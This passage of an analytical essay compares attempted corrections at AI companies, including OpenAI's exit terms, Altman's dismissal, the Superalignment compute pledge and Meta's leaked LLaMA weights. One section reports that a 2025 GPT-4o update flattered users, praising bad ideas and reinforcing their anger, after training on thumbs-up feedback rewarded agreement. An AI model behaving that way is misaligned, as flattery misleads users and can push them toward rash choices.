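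The amounts at stake are also much larger now. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in February 2024 to $852 billion in March 2026. If Nora's 300 units had grown in value as fast as the company, they would be worth about $15 million, although new shares issued to investors would reduce that somewhat. In the invented example, if silence were worth ten times as much and the other costs stayed the same, keeping the threat would be worth $120 million even after publicity. If the costs in staff and reputation grew just as fast, dropping the threat would still be the better choice. The conclusion that silence wasn't worth buying in 2024 may therefore not apply to a much larger company.

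OpenAI would find it hard to break its written promise to former employees, but a new employee who signs a new agreement has no such promise to rely on.

Recent whistleblower laws would only partly prevent OpenAI from returning to the old terms. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it covers safety disclosures only when the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is protected. The final version mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger may not be protected.

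The law might not survive in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would replace state frontier-safety laws, including California's, with federal rules. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft has its own whistleblower protections.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would go further than SB 53. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and protect reports of any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that a company has failed to address properly, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also bar companies from punishing people after they leave, and no contract or arbitration clause could waive these rights. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley's office links the bill directly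 to AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements.

If Nora told a member of Congress about the four days of testing and OpenAI cancelled her equity in response, she could complain to the Labor Department. After 180 days without a final decision, she could sue and ask for a jury. The bill's provision for double back pay would do little for her, because she had resigned and was owed no salary. She would need to recover the equity as compensation or as another "appropriate remedy". If she told a newspaper instead, the bill would not protect her, since it covers only reports to officials, Congress and people within the company. Under either law, OpenAI could therefore ask for a promise not to criticise it in public, as long as it left those channels open.

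The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its health and labour committee, where it has stalled. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Legal 500, Grassley tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The defence bill's future was uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

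If the bill hasn't passed by the start of January, it will lapse with this Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That won't necessarily hurt the bill's chances, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

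## Three corrections that failed

All three features were present when OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, so that episode can't show which of them mattered. Failed corrections are more informative if they lacked at least one of the features. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back in the job five days later. OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI, but people who knew the team's work say the company never supplied it. Meta tried to take back a language model that had leaked onto the internet. "Failed" here means only that the correction did not take hold, and people still disagree about whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

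### Five days without Altman

The board was trying to undo its own choice of chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman's lack of candour with the board was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no example. The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever and three outsiders with no equity in OpenAI, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The non-profit's directors had a duty to put its mission first, and those without equity had less reason to worry about the share price.

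The board had the authority to dismiss Altman without the consent of investors or staff, and doing so didn't require recalling any software. But the board couldn't run the company without people who stood to lose a great deal of money.

OpenAI's staff were partway through a tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the offer was due to end in early December, the buyers had not yet wired the money, and the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by the Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell either no longer expected a sale or expected a lower price. The Information reported that the buyers had meant to take up to $1 billion of stock. That would have been $1.3 million for each of 770 employees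 if split evenly, although other holders would have taken part of it.

Investors also stood to lose money, and some considered writing their holdings down to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the possible write-down seemed designed to make the board resign. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter in which staff threatened to quit. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of the 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

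Microsoft made that threat much easier to issue. Employees who threaten to resign normally risk their salaries, but early that Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group. Gulf News reported that the employees wrote in their letter to the board that Microsoft had "positions for all OpenAI employees".

Many of the signers probably didn't want jobs at Microsoft. According to Wccftech's summary of Business Insider's reporting, a former employee called the plan a bluff, and others felt pressure to sign. Moving to Microsoft would have meant giving up OpenAI equity and the share sale. So fewer employees would have left than the 97 percent who signed the letter. The board couldn't safely find out how many, because if even a third of the signers meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people.

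The board might have kept more of them by explaining itself, and it had plenty of material. At the directors' request, Sutskever had prepared a document on Altman's conduct that he said ran to 52 pages, according to *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, Reuters' report on his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The public heard this testimony two and a half years later, too late to affect the outcome. Even Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, didn't get the details at the time. He testified that the board's wording "just didn't sort of suffice" and that he thought the directors could have told him what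 the incidents were, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*.

The board crisis is weaker evidence against the visibility explanation than it seems, because the fault behind the dismissal was closer to hidden than visible. Few corporate decisions have ever had a larger audience, but that audience saw a popular chief executive lose his job for a reason that nobody would specify, so almost nobody could inspect the fault. In May 2024, by contrast, Vox published the contracts and readers could judge them for themselves.

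A fuller explanation probably wouldn't have been enough. Much of the board's case has since come out, and Altman still runs OpenAI. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins and didn't settle whether the board had been right. By then, removing Altman would have put a company worth $852 billion at risk, so his still being in charge in 2026 is weak evidence about what staff would have accepted in 2023.

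Sutskever changed sides within days and signed the staff's letter. He testified that if he hadn't, "the company would be destroyed", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). His stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, may have influenced him, but a director who cared only about the mission would have had the same fear, because a non-profit can do little with a company without staff. The directors without equity looked for another way out, including a merger in which the rival company Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but in the end they accepted Altman's return too. Equity could influence them only indirectly, through the staff who held it.

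Most of the staff would say that the dismissal was the mistake and that Altman's return within five days was a successful correction. A law firm's investigation later gave them partial support, concluding that his conduct "did not mandate removal". On this view the episode fits the low-cost explanation. Taking Altman back cost the staff nothing and rescued their share sale, so the money that made his dismissal hard to sustain also made it easy to reverse. The sale was on again as soon as he returned, and Bloomberg reported it complete the following February.

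### Whether equity holders decided both outcomes

OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly opposed the November 2023 correction, and many pressed for the one in May 2024. Their equity could explain both. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in non-profit law, argues that the employees wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". She adds that staff had moved from the non-profit to the for-profit company, which left few people to stand up for the non-profit.

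Suppose Nora had still been working at OpenAI through both episodes, with 300 vested units worth $1.5 million. She could have lost all of it in November 2023 if the company had collapsed, or under the exit terms in May 2024 if she had resigned and refused to sign. In theory, the exit terms could also have benefited her, because everyone else would own slightly more of the company each time OpenAI cancelled a former colleague's units. But she held such a small part of an $86 billion company that cancelling another $1.5 million of units would have made her only about $26 richer. She therefore had a financial interest in bringing Altman back and in getting rid of the exit terms.

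The June 2024 changes to share sales fit this pattern too. Every current employee could expect to benefit one day from the higher limit for former staff, and current staff kept priority where the two groups' interests conflicted.

Still, staff who admired Altman and disliked seeing colleagues threatened would have behaved the same way. The 747 signers very probably included recent recruits with no vested units, though they could expect some later. A few holders have also acted against their financial interest. Hilton, still a holder in 2024, later opposed the restructuring that removed the cap on what OpenAI's equity could earn, and Kokotajlo had been ready to give up all his units.

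These exceptions show that equity doesn't determine what any one person will do, but they are too few to support many conclusions about the majority. A better test would compare the order in which people signed the letter with how much equity they held, but nobody has published one. If those with the most to lose signed first, the financial explanation would look much stronger. Equity seems a good explanation of why hardly anyone refused to sign, but it is less certain that it explains why the revolt began.

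The financial explanation also predicts that employees will put little pressure on OpenAI to make a correction that takes resources away from its products, because such a correction doesn't raise the value of their units.

### A fifth of the computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to that.

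Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, at a level far below 20 percent. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, but executives routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

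Five sources said the team's computing shortage got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the failed attempt to remove Altman also helped break the computing pledge. A shortage from the start could mean that OpenAI never planned to keep the pledge, or made it without working out where the chips would come from.

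OpenAI's executives could have corrected this on their own by supplying the promised computing power, or at least by announcing that they were withdrawing the promise. They had nothing in circulation to recall. They learned that the failure was public at almost the same time as they faced questions about the exit terms. Kahn's article appeared on 21 May 2024, the day before OpenAI promised to release former employees from their non-disparagement terms. OpenAI didn't bring back the Superalignment team, which it had just disbanded.

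Keeping the pledge would have cost far more than dropping the exit terms. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. If OpenAI spent only half of that on computing, a fifth of the computing budget would be $1 billion, nearly forty times the $27 million that the hypothetical company described earlier gave up by dropping its threat. The true figure could be very different, but it would have to be many times smaller to change the comparison. GPUs were also scarce, so any that went to the team could not be used to train or run a product.

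How much OpenAI owed depends on what the promise meant, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team what it meant. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 GPUs by July 2023.

| Possible meaning | What the team gets in the first year | When a breach becomes clear |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20,000 GPUs | Within months |
| 5% in each of four years | 5,000 GPUs | Within a year |
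| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 GPUs | July 2027 |

Because the promise was based on a fixed amount of computing power, it became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company added GPUs. If its stock doubled every year, 20,000 GPUs would be 20 percent of the total in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth. On the loosest reading, OpenAI still hasn't broken its promise, although the team that was meant to use the computing power no longer exists. A defender could fairly reply that OpenAI committed the computing power to a research problem and could give it to other people working on that problem, but OpenAI would then need to say who they are.

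In July 2024, five U.S. senators asked OpenAI about the pledge in the same letter that raised the exit terms. Their first question was whether the company planned to honour it. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was really spending. OpenAI could therefore avoid giving a number by answering yes.

Jason Kwon answered yes. According to Bloomberg's summary of his reply, OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for "safety-related research over multiple years". If the summary is accurate, the promise had become much easier to keep. The period had changed from four years to "multiple years", and the work had broadened from research on controlling superhuman systems to a category that might include testing upcoming products for offensive answers. Altman and Brockman had already signalled this shift in May, when they responded to Leike by emphasising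 tests of models under development over theoretical work on future ones.

Meanwhile, the people who might have used the computing power were leaving. In August 2024 Fortune named eight safety researchers who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

No public accounting of the pledged 20 percent is known. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and was adding new safety monitoring, which would increase compute use by about 20 percent. The match with the pledge is probably a coincidence, because monitoring current models is different work from researching how to control future ones, and OpenAI is not known to have connected the two. But the monitoring suggests that OpenAI can devote roughly this much compute to safety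 when it decides to, which makes it harder to argue that the original pledge required more than the company could spare.

The computing pledge is the closest available comparison to the exit terms, because the same executives faced both complaints in the same week and the same senators followed up on both. OpenAI corrected the exit terms but not the computing pledge, which would have been more expensive, as we would expect if low cost explains why the first correction succeeded.

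Besides cost, the two cases differed in how many people they affected. The exit terms threatened every employee, while the GPU shortage directly hurt a team that had about 25 people left at the end. That fits the financial explanation's prediction that few colleagues would fight for the pledge. The release was also much easier to verify. Nora could read her own notice and know that OpenAI had written to her, but nobody outside the company could check whether a team had received a fifth of an undisclosed total. Either difference alone might have let OpenAI leave the pledge unmet, even if the computing power had been cheap.

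The exit terms had also helped hide the broken pledge. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their vested equity.

### The copies Meta could not recall

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan a week later, and that the models beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all twenty tasks in their evaluation. The correction was meant to restore Meta's control over who had the weights.

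Meta's method took little effort. It sent websites takedown requests, which are formal complaints that a page infringes copyright. The requests worked on the sites that received them. Vice reported that one user's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had gone offline, and that the chief executive of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had warned people not to upload the weights. Later that month, GitHub applied Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to a network of 403 repositories, made up of one project and its copies.

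None of this made the model hard to find. CyberScoop had already reported that anyone could download it by torrent, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. A torrent has no central website to shut down. Each person who downloads the file can also pass pieces of it to others, so it remains available as long as the people connected have all the pieces between them. Meta couldn't write to thousands of unknown downloaders the way it could write to GitHub. The weights were also easy to keep, since the largest model has 65 billion parameters at two bytes each, a total of 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

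A recall of this kind works only if it is complete. Suppose 1,000 people had copies and Meta persuaded 990 of them to delete theirs. Any of the remaining ten could supply everyone else again. If OpenAI's release notice had reached 990 of 1,000 former employees, those 990 would have been freed and would remain free even though it missed the other ten. Contracts can be corrected one person at a time, which is a large advantage regardless of how willing the company is.

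LLaMA is an imperfect test because Meta soon lost its reason to stop the model spreading when it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download in July 2023. A smaller case from April 2024 avoids part of this problem. Microsoft researchers published a model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded and reposted it by then. The model spread even though Microsoft noticed the fault itself and acted much faster than OpenAI did over its exit terms.

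Collingridge's dilemma, which he set out in 1980, is that people can't foresee a technology's harms until it has become hard to change. He doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and advised people to favour decisions that would be easy to reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

The second half of the dilemma fits LLaMA well. Before 24 February, Meta could have kept the weights on its own computers and let researchers use the model remotely. A week later, it no longer had that option. The first half fits less well, because a leak is easy to foresee when a company sends files to many outsiders. Meta presumably saw the risk and accepted it.

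Collingridge's idea also covers decisions that become hard to change without diffusion, because other people have arranged their affairs around them. Altman's position had become hard to change in this way by November 2023, when the share sale, Microsoft's investment and the savings of hundreds of employees all depended on him. Removing him in 2019, the year he became chief executive, would have met much less resistance, but the board would also have had much less evidence.

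OpenAI's exit terms also dated from 2019, but after five years almost nothing depended on them. No investor had bought shares because of the non-disparagement clause, and no product would stop working without it. So the no-diffusion explanation is probably too narrow. Whether people have come to rely on a decision may matter more. The spread of model weights is an extreme case, because no amount of money or goodwill can reverse it.

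### The cases compared

| Case | Who could make the correction | Cost | Could outsiders see the fault? | Diffusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms, 2024 | OpenAI | Low once the terms were public | Yes, in the contracts | None | Largely succeeded |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The board, if staff stayed | Very high for staff and investors | They saw the dismissal but not the reasons | None | Reversed in five days |
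| Computing pledge, 2023–24 | OpenAI | High | Partly, with no agreed measure | None | Restated in looser terms |
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Nobody alone | Low to attempt | Yes | Beyond recall | Copies survived |

The dismissal supports the low-cost claim, provided that "cost" includes losses to people whose cooperation the decision-makers need. The directors without equity had no stake to lose, but the correction still failed. The dismissal also gives the visibility claim some support, because the reasons for it stayed hidden, and it shows that a correction can fail even when nothing has spread.

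The computing pledge is better evidence for the low-cost claim because it otherwise had much in common with the exit-terms case. It also counts against any version of the visibility claim that treats publicity as enough by itself, since Kahn's article and a letter from five senators led only to new wording. Like the dismissal, the pledge failed without any diffusion.

The LLaMA leak supports the no-diffusion claim, and it is the only one of the three failures in which just one feature was clearly missing. Everyone could see the leak, and takedown letters cost Meta very little, but copies of the model had already spread. This problem was different from high cost, because Meta didn't know who had the copies and so could not have bought them all back at any price.

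These failures could not refute the strong versions of the claims, because only a correction that succeeded despite a high cost, a hidden fault or wide diffusion could do that.

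## Corrections that succeeded under other conditions

Like OpenAI, Anthropic asked some departing workers to sign away their right to criticise it, but it dropped most of these terms in the summer of 2024 with hardly any press coverage. This makes it a useful case for examining whether a correction needs publicity. Four later reversals, by OpenAI or its president, raise doubts about the other claims. None of the five is a clean test, mostly because the people involved reversed only part of a decision.

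### Anthropic's severance terms

A few weeks after OpenAI sent its release notices, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, the discussion forum he runs, that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to promise never to criticise it and never to mention the promise. He said he knew this from private information he couldn't share. Readers therefore had his accusation but no contract to examine, which was far less evidence than Vox had given the public in May.

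Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same discussion (collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*) that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had later decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people raising safety concerns. McCandlish posted from a new, unverified account, but a commenter noted that another co-founder, Jack Clark, had confirmed on Twitter that this was the company's official position.

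McCandlish's date of 1 June was fifteen days after Piper's first report on OpenAI and about a month before the questions about Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic began correcting the fault when almost nobody outside the company knew about it. But everyone in the industry had just watched OpenAI suffer for a harsher version of the same practice, and Anthropic could easily guess that someone would ask about its own. A critical post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* concludes, less flatteringly, that Anthropic backed off only after the criticism of OpenAI. Both accounts could be true. Like Kwon's claim that OpenAI had caught its problem in April, McCandlish's date came without a supporting document, though Anthropic did have an obvious reason to start then.

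The June work also concerned Anthropic's standard agreements, which employees leaving in the future would sign. The company did not announce its offer to people who had already signed until after Habryka's post. OpenAI had made its concessions in the same order.

*Neel Nanda's Shortform* provides the best check on the official reply. Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that he had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement when he left in mid-2022 after six months. He had no equity to lose, and Anthropic gave him a cash payment and paid for an independent lawyer. McCandlish had expressed regret that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but the clause Nanda published explicitly required both sides to keep the "terms and existence of this agreement" secret. When Habryka pressed the point, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic wasn't denying it had ever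 offered confidential terms, only saying that people were now free to discuss them.

Nanda's non-disparagement clause was mutual, the kind that OpenAI had left out of its release. At his request, Anthropic released him from both his non-disparagement and confidentiality obligations. McCandlish said the company would continue to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements. A company can therefore release a former employee from a mutual clause while remaining bound by it, so the fact that the clauses were mutual probably wasn't what stopped OpenAI from doing the same.

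Nanda had to ask, though. For signers who didn't write in, Anthropic promised only that they could reveal the clause and raise safety concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, similarly still allows non-disparagement clauses as long as they don't stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. A former employee who objects to how Anthropic treats its staff might still have to keep quiet. Anthropic's board can also change the policy, although the company has promised to publish any changes.

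Anthropic gave up slightly more than OpenAI did. It had paid for silence with money it didn't already owe, so a court would have been more likely to enforce the promise. It still gave up little, and nothing had spread beyond the company. There had been no public exposé of Anthropic's own contracts. An accusation on a specialist forum was enough, perhaps because the forum's readers include Anthropic's employees, some of whom joined the discussion, and researchers it would like to hire. Kokotajlo's comments on a forum had not moved OpenAI that spring, but by July such clauses were notorious.

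### A model that many people used and only OpenAI held

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced users' anger and doubts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During part of training, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked helpful alone, had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

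Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, which didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users posted examples all weekend, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes alarm among AI experts and former executives as well. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

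ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had a copy of the model. It ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could replace it for everybody by replacing it there. Far fewer people downloaded Meta's leaked weights, but Meta could do nothing about their copies. A model can therefore have hundreds of millions of users without any diffusion, and the April update fits the no-diffusion claim despite its reach.

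Wide use does make a fault more harmful while it lasts. If ChatGPT's encouragement led one in 100,000 of those users to do something rash that weekend, the rollback would have come too late to help 5,000 people.

It can also make a withdrawal harder, as GPT-4o's later history shows. In August 2025 OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users objected. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, and more than 20,000 had signed petitions. Altman had admitted that the model was harming some users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT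 users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build imitations.

OpenAI had full technical control of GPT-4o throughout. It could delete a four-day-old update almost overnight because nobody had yet built habits around it, but it needed six months to retire a model that people had grown attached to. The August removal was mainly a product replacement, so it isn't strictly a failed correction. Reliance obstructed OpenAI much as it had protected Altman's job in 2023, and in both cases nothing had spread beyond the company.

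OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop training on their reactions.

### The non-profit keeps control

A non-profit board had controlled OpenAI's for-profit business from the start. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. According to Lovely's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, investors had reportedly begun demanding the change after the board briefly dismissed Altman.

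The opposition included Elon Musk's lawsuit, the brief by twelve former employees and objections from leaders of charities. Diane Papan, a California legislator, introduced a bill that would have blocked the plan, then turned it into a bill about aircraft liens without explanation. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, were a far greater threat to OpenAI because they oversee charities in those states. Both were reportedly looking into the plan, and either could have challenged it in court.

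In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The restructuring it completed that October gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

People who regard this as a real correction can point to that power and to the Foundation's money. Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г* reports that the Foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It had ended 2024 with assets of about $14 million. A summary of an OpenAI event about the restructuring describes a "nonprofit with unprecedented resources" alongside a company with enough capital to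 pay for its computing.

Critics considered the correction partial at best. A month after the May announcement, Fortune (2025) covered a report in which two watchdog groups still objected to OpenAI's profit-driven direction and questioned its leaders' commitment to safety. The October terms also removed the cap on what investors and staff could earn, a central part of the original design.

As a simplified example of what removing the caps did, suppose they had limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total (an invented figure), with everything beyond that going to the non-profit.

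| OpenAI eventually pays out | Non-profit's share with the caps | Non-profit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any extra shares |

The new terms are better for the non-profit if OpenAI does merely very well, but much worse if it becomes one of the most valuable enterprises in history, which is the outcome the cap was meant to address.

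The reversal looks genuine on control but doubtful on money. Even the control depends on directors being willing to use it, and almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. The board crisis had already shown that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive can be nearly useless in practice.

This case is only partly an example of a company making an expensive correction. OpenAI abandoned a plan that had not yet taken effect, which is easier than undoing something people have already built on. It also kept the part its investors cared about most. Cancelling the whole restructuring could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, because its $40 billion funding round of March 2025 could have shrunk by half if the company failed to restructure by the end of the year. Leaving the non-profit in formal control, with ordinary uncapped shares for everyone else, let the restructuring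 go ahead. The attorneys general got further than the five senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024, very likely because they could have taken the company to court.

### The Pentagon contract

Early in 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to accept new contract terms. Anthropic refused because it thought the wording could allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. As the deadline approached, Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI for classified systems.

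Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that OpenAI published some of the terms on Saturday, and that outside readers doubted they would hold the Pentagon to the promised limits. On Monday Altman announced that the company had amended the contract to rule out more clearly the use of its services in surveillance programmes. The new wording he posted didn't mention autonomous weapons.

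The pressure came from several groups at once. Activists had chalked questions on the pavement outside OpenAI's offices. One employee told Gold that many people inside the company respected Anthropic for refusing and thought OpenAI had rushed. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted before the amendment that the deal didn't seem worth it. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October, wanted an independent lawyer to examine the amended language. Altman told staff on Tuesday that hurrying the deal had been a mistake, but also that OpenAI couldn't decide which military operations were acceptable. Three days is too short a period to tell which of these groups influenced him.

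OpenAI could change its exit terms and the GPT-4o update alone, but it needed the Pentagon's agreement to amend this contract, and the Pentagon had just punished another company for insisting on limits. The Pentagon may have wanted a replacement supplier badly enough to concede something, or it may have agreed because the new wording restricted it very little. Wang shared legal analyses on both sides, including one that called the amendment "weasel language". Outsiders would need the full contract to settle the matter, so it is safest to call the amendment a partial correction of uncertain substance. OpenAI kept the contract, and the added wording left the weapons question unchanged.

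### Brockman's second $25 million

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said they would give another $25 million in 2026, and told The New York Times in February that the money would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second donation never came.

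OpenAI's employees had been objecting to the connection. At a tense meeting in May they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June Jason Kwon previewed a public statement for staff. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) then said that no outside political group spoke for the company and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give more "at this time", which the public found out at the end of September.

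*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff. The order of events mostly supports that, as does Brockman's own message. But "forced" may be too strong, because the payment was already late by the time of the May meeting and he may have been having doubts before then. The most striking protest came too late to have caused his decision. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that in July seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that favours tighter safety rules. That was less than 1 percent of what Brockman had withheld. If the staff changed his mind, they did so because he had to work with them every day.

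Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. It also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and in October it was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Transformer doubted that OpenAI was as distant from the group as OpenAI said, because one of the group's operatives had called it a "corporate funder" with "a say".

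Brockman's decision is weak evidence about corporate corrections. The money was his own, he hadn't yet paid it, and backing out saved him $25 million. His staff evidently had influence over him, but we can't infer from this whether they could have made OpenAI give up something it valued.

### What a correction can do without

| Case | What makes it a useful test | Who had to agree | What stayed in place |
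|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's severance terms, 2024 | Little publicity | Anthropic | Possible limits on criticism unrelated to safety |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Very wide use | OpenAI | Training on user feedback |
| Non-profit control, 2025 | High stakes for investors | OpenAI, its main investors and, in effect, two attorneys general | Uncapped returns |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | A second party to persuade | OpenAI and the Pentagon | No added wording on weapons |
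| Brockman's donation, 2026 | Pressure from staff | Brockman | The first $25 million |

Of the conditions for success, the most likely to be necessary is that the correction requires only a small sacrifice, at least when nobody can compel the company. No one in these cases gave up anything very valuable, and where a correction was partial, the company tended to keep what would have been hardest to give up. In two cases, the company's refusal isn't the only evidence of how much a fuller concession would have required. The funding round meant that abandoning the restructuring could cost up to $20 billion, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows what a supplier risked by holding out for firmer limits. An official who can block the company's plans may be able to get more than it would volunteer, but the restructuring suggests that even then the company will look for the smallest acceptable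 concession.

The absence of diffusion may also be necessary for a correction to succeed, but we can't tell from these cases, because nothing had diffused in any of them. A correction can probably still succeed after diffusion if the holders want it too. Software companies routinely fix faults in millions of copies they don't control by sending out security updates that the owners are glad to install. Meta's problem was that the people who had its weights wanted to keep them.

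Success seems to depend on whether the fault is visible to people whose goodwill the company needs. They may be customers, recruits or regulators, and very often they are its own staff. Wider publicity looks helpful, but Anthropic corrected its contracts without a newspaper investigation of them, and says it started work before outsiders had asked.

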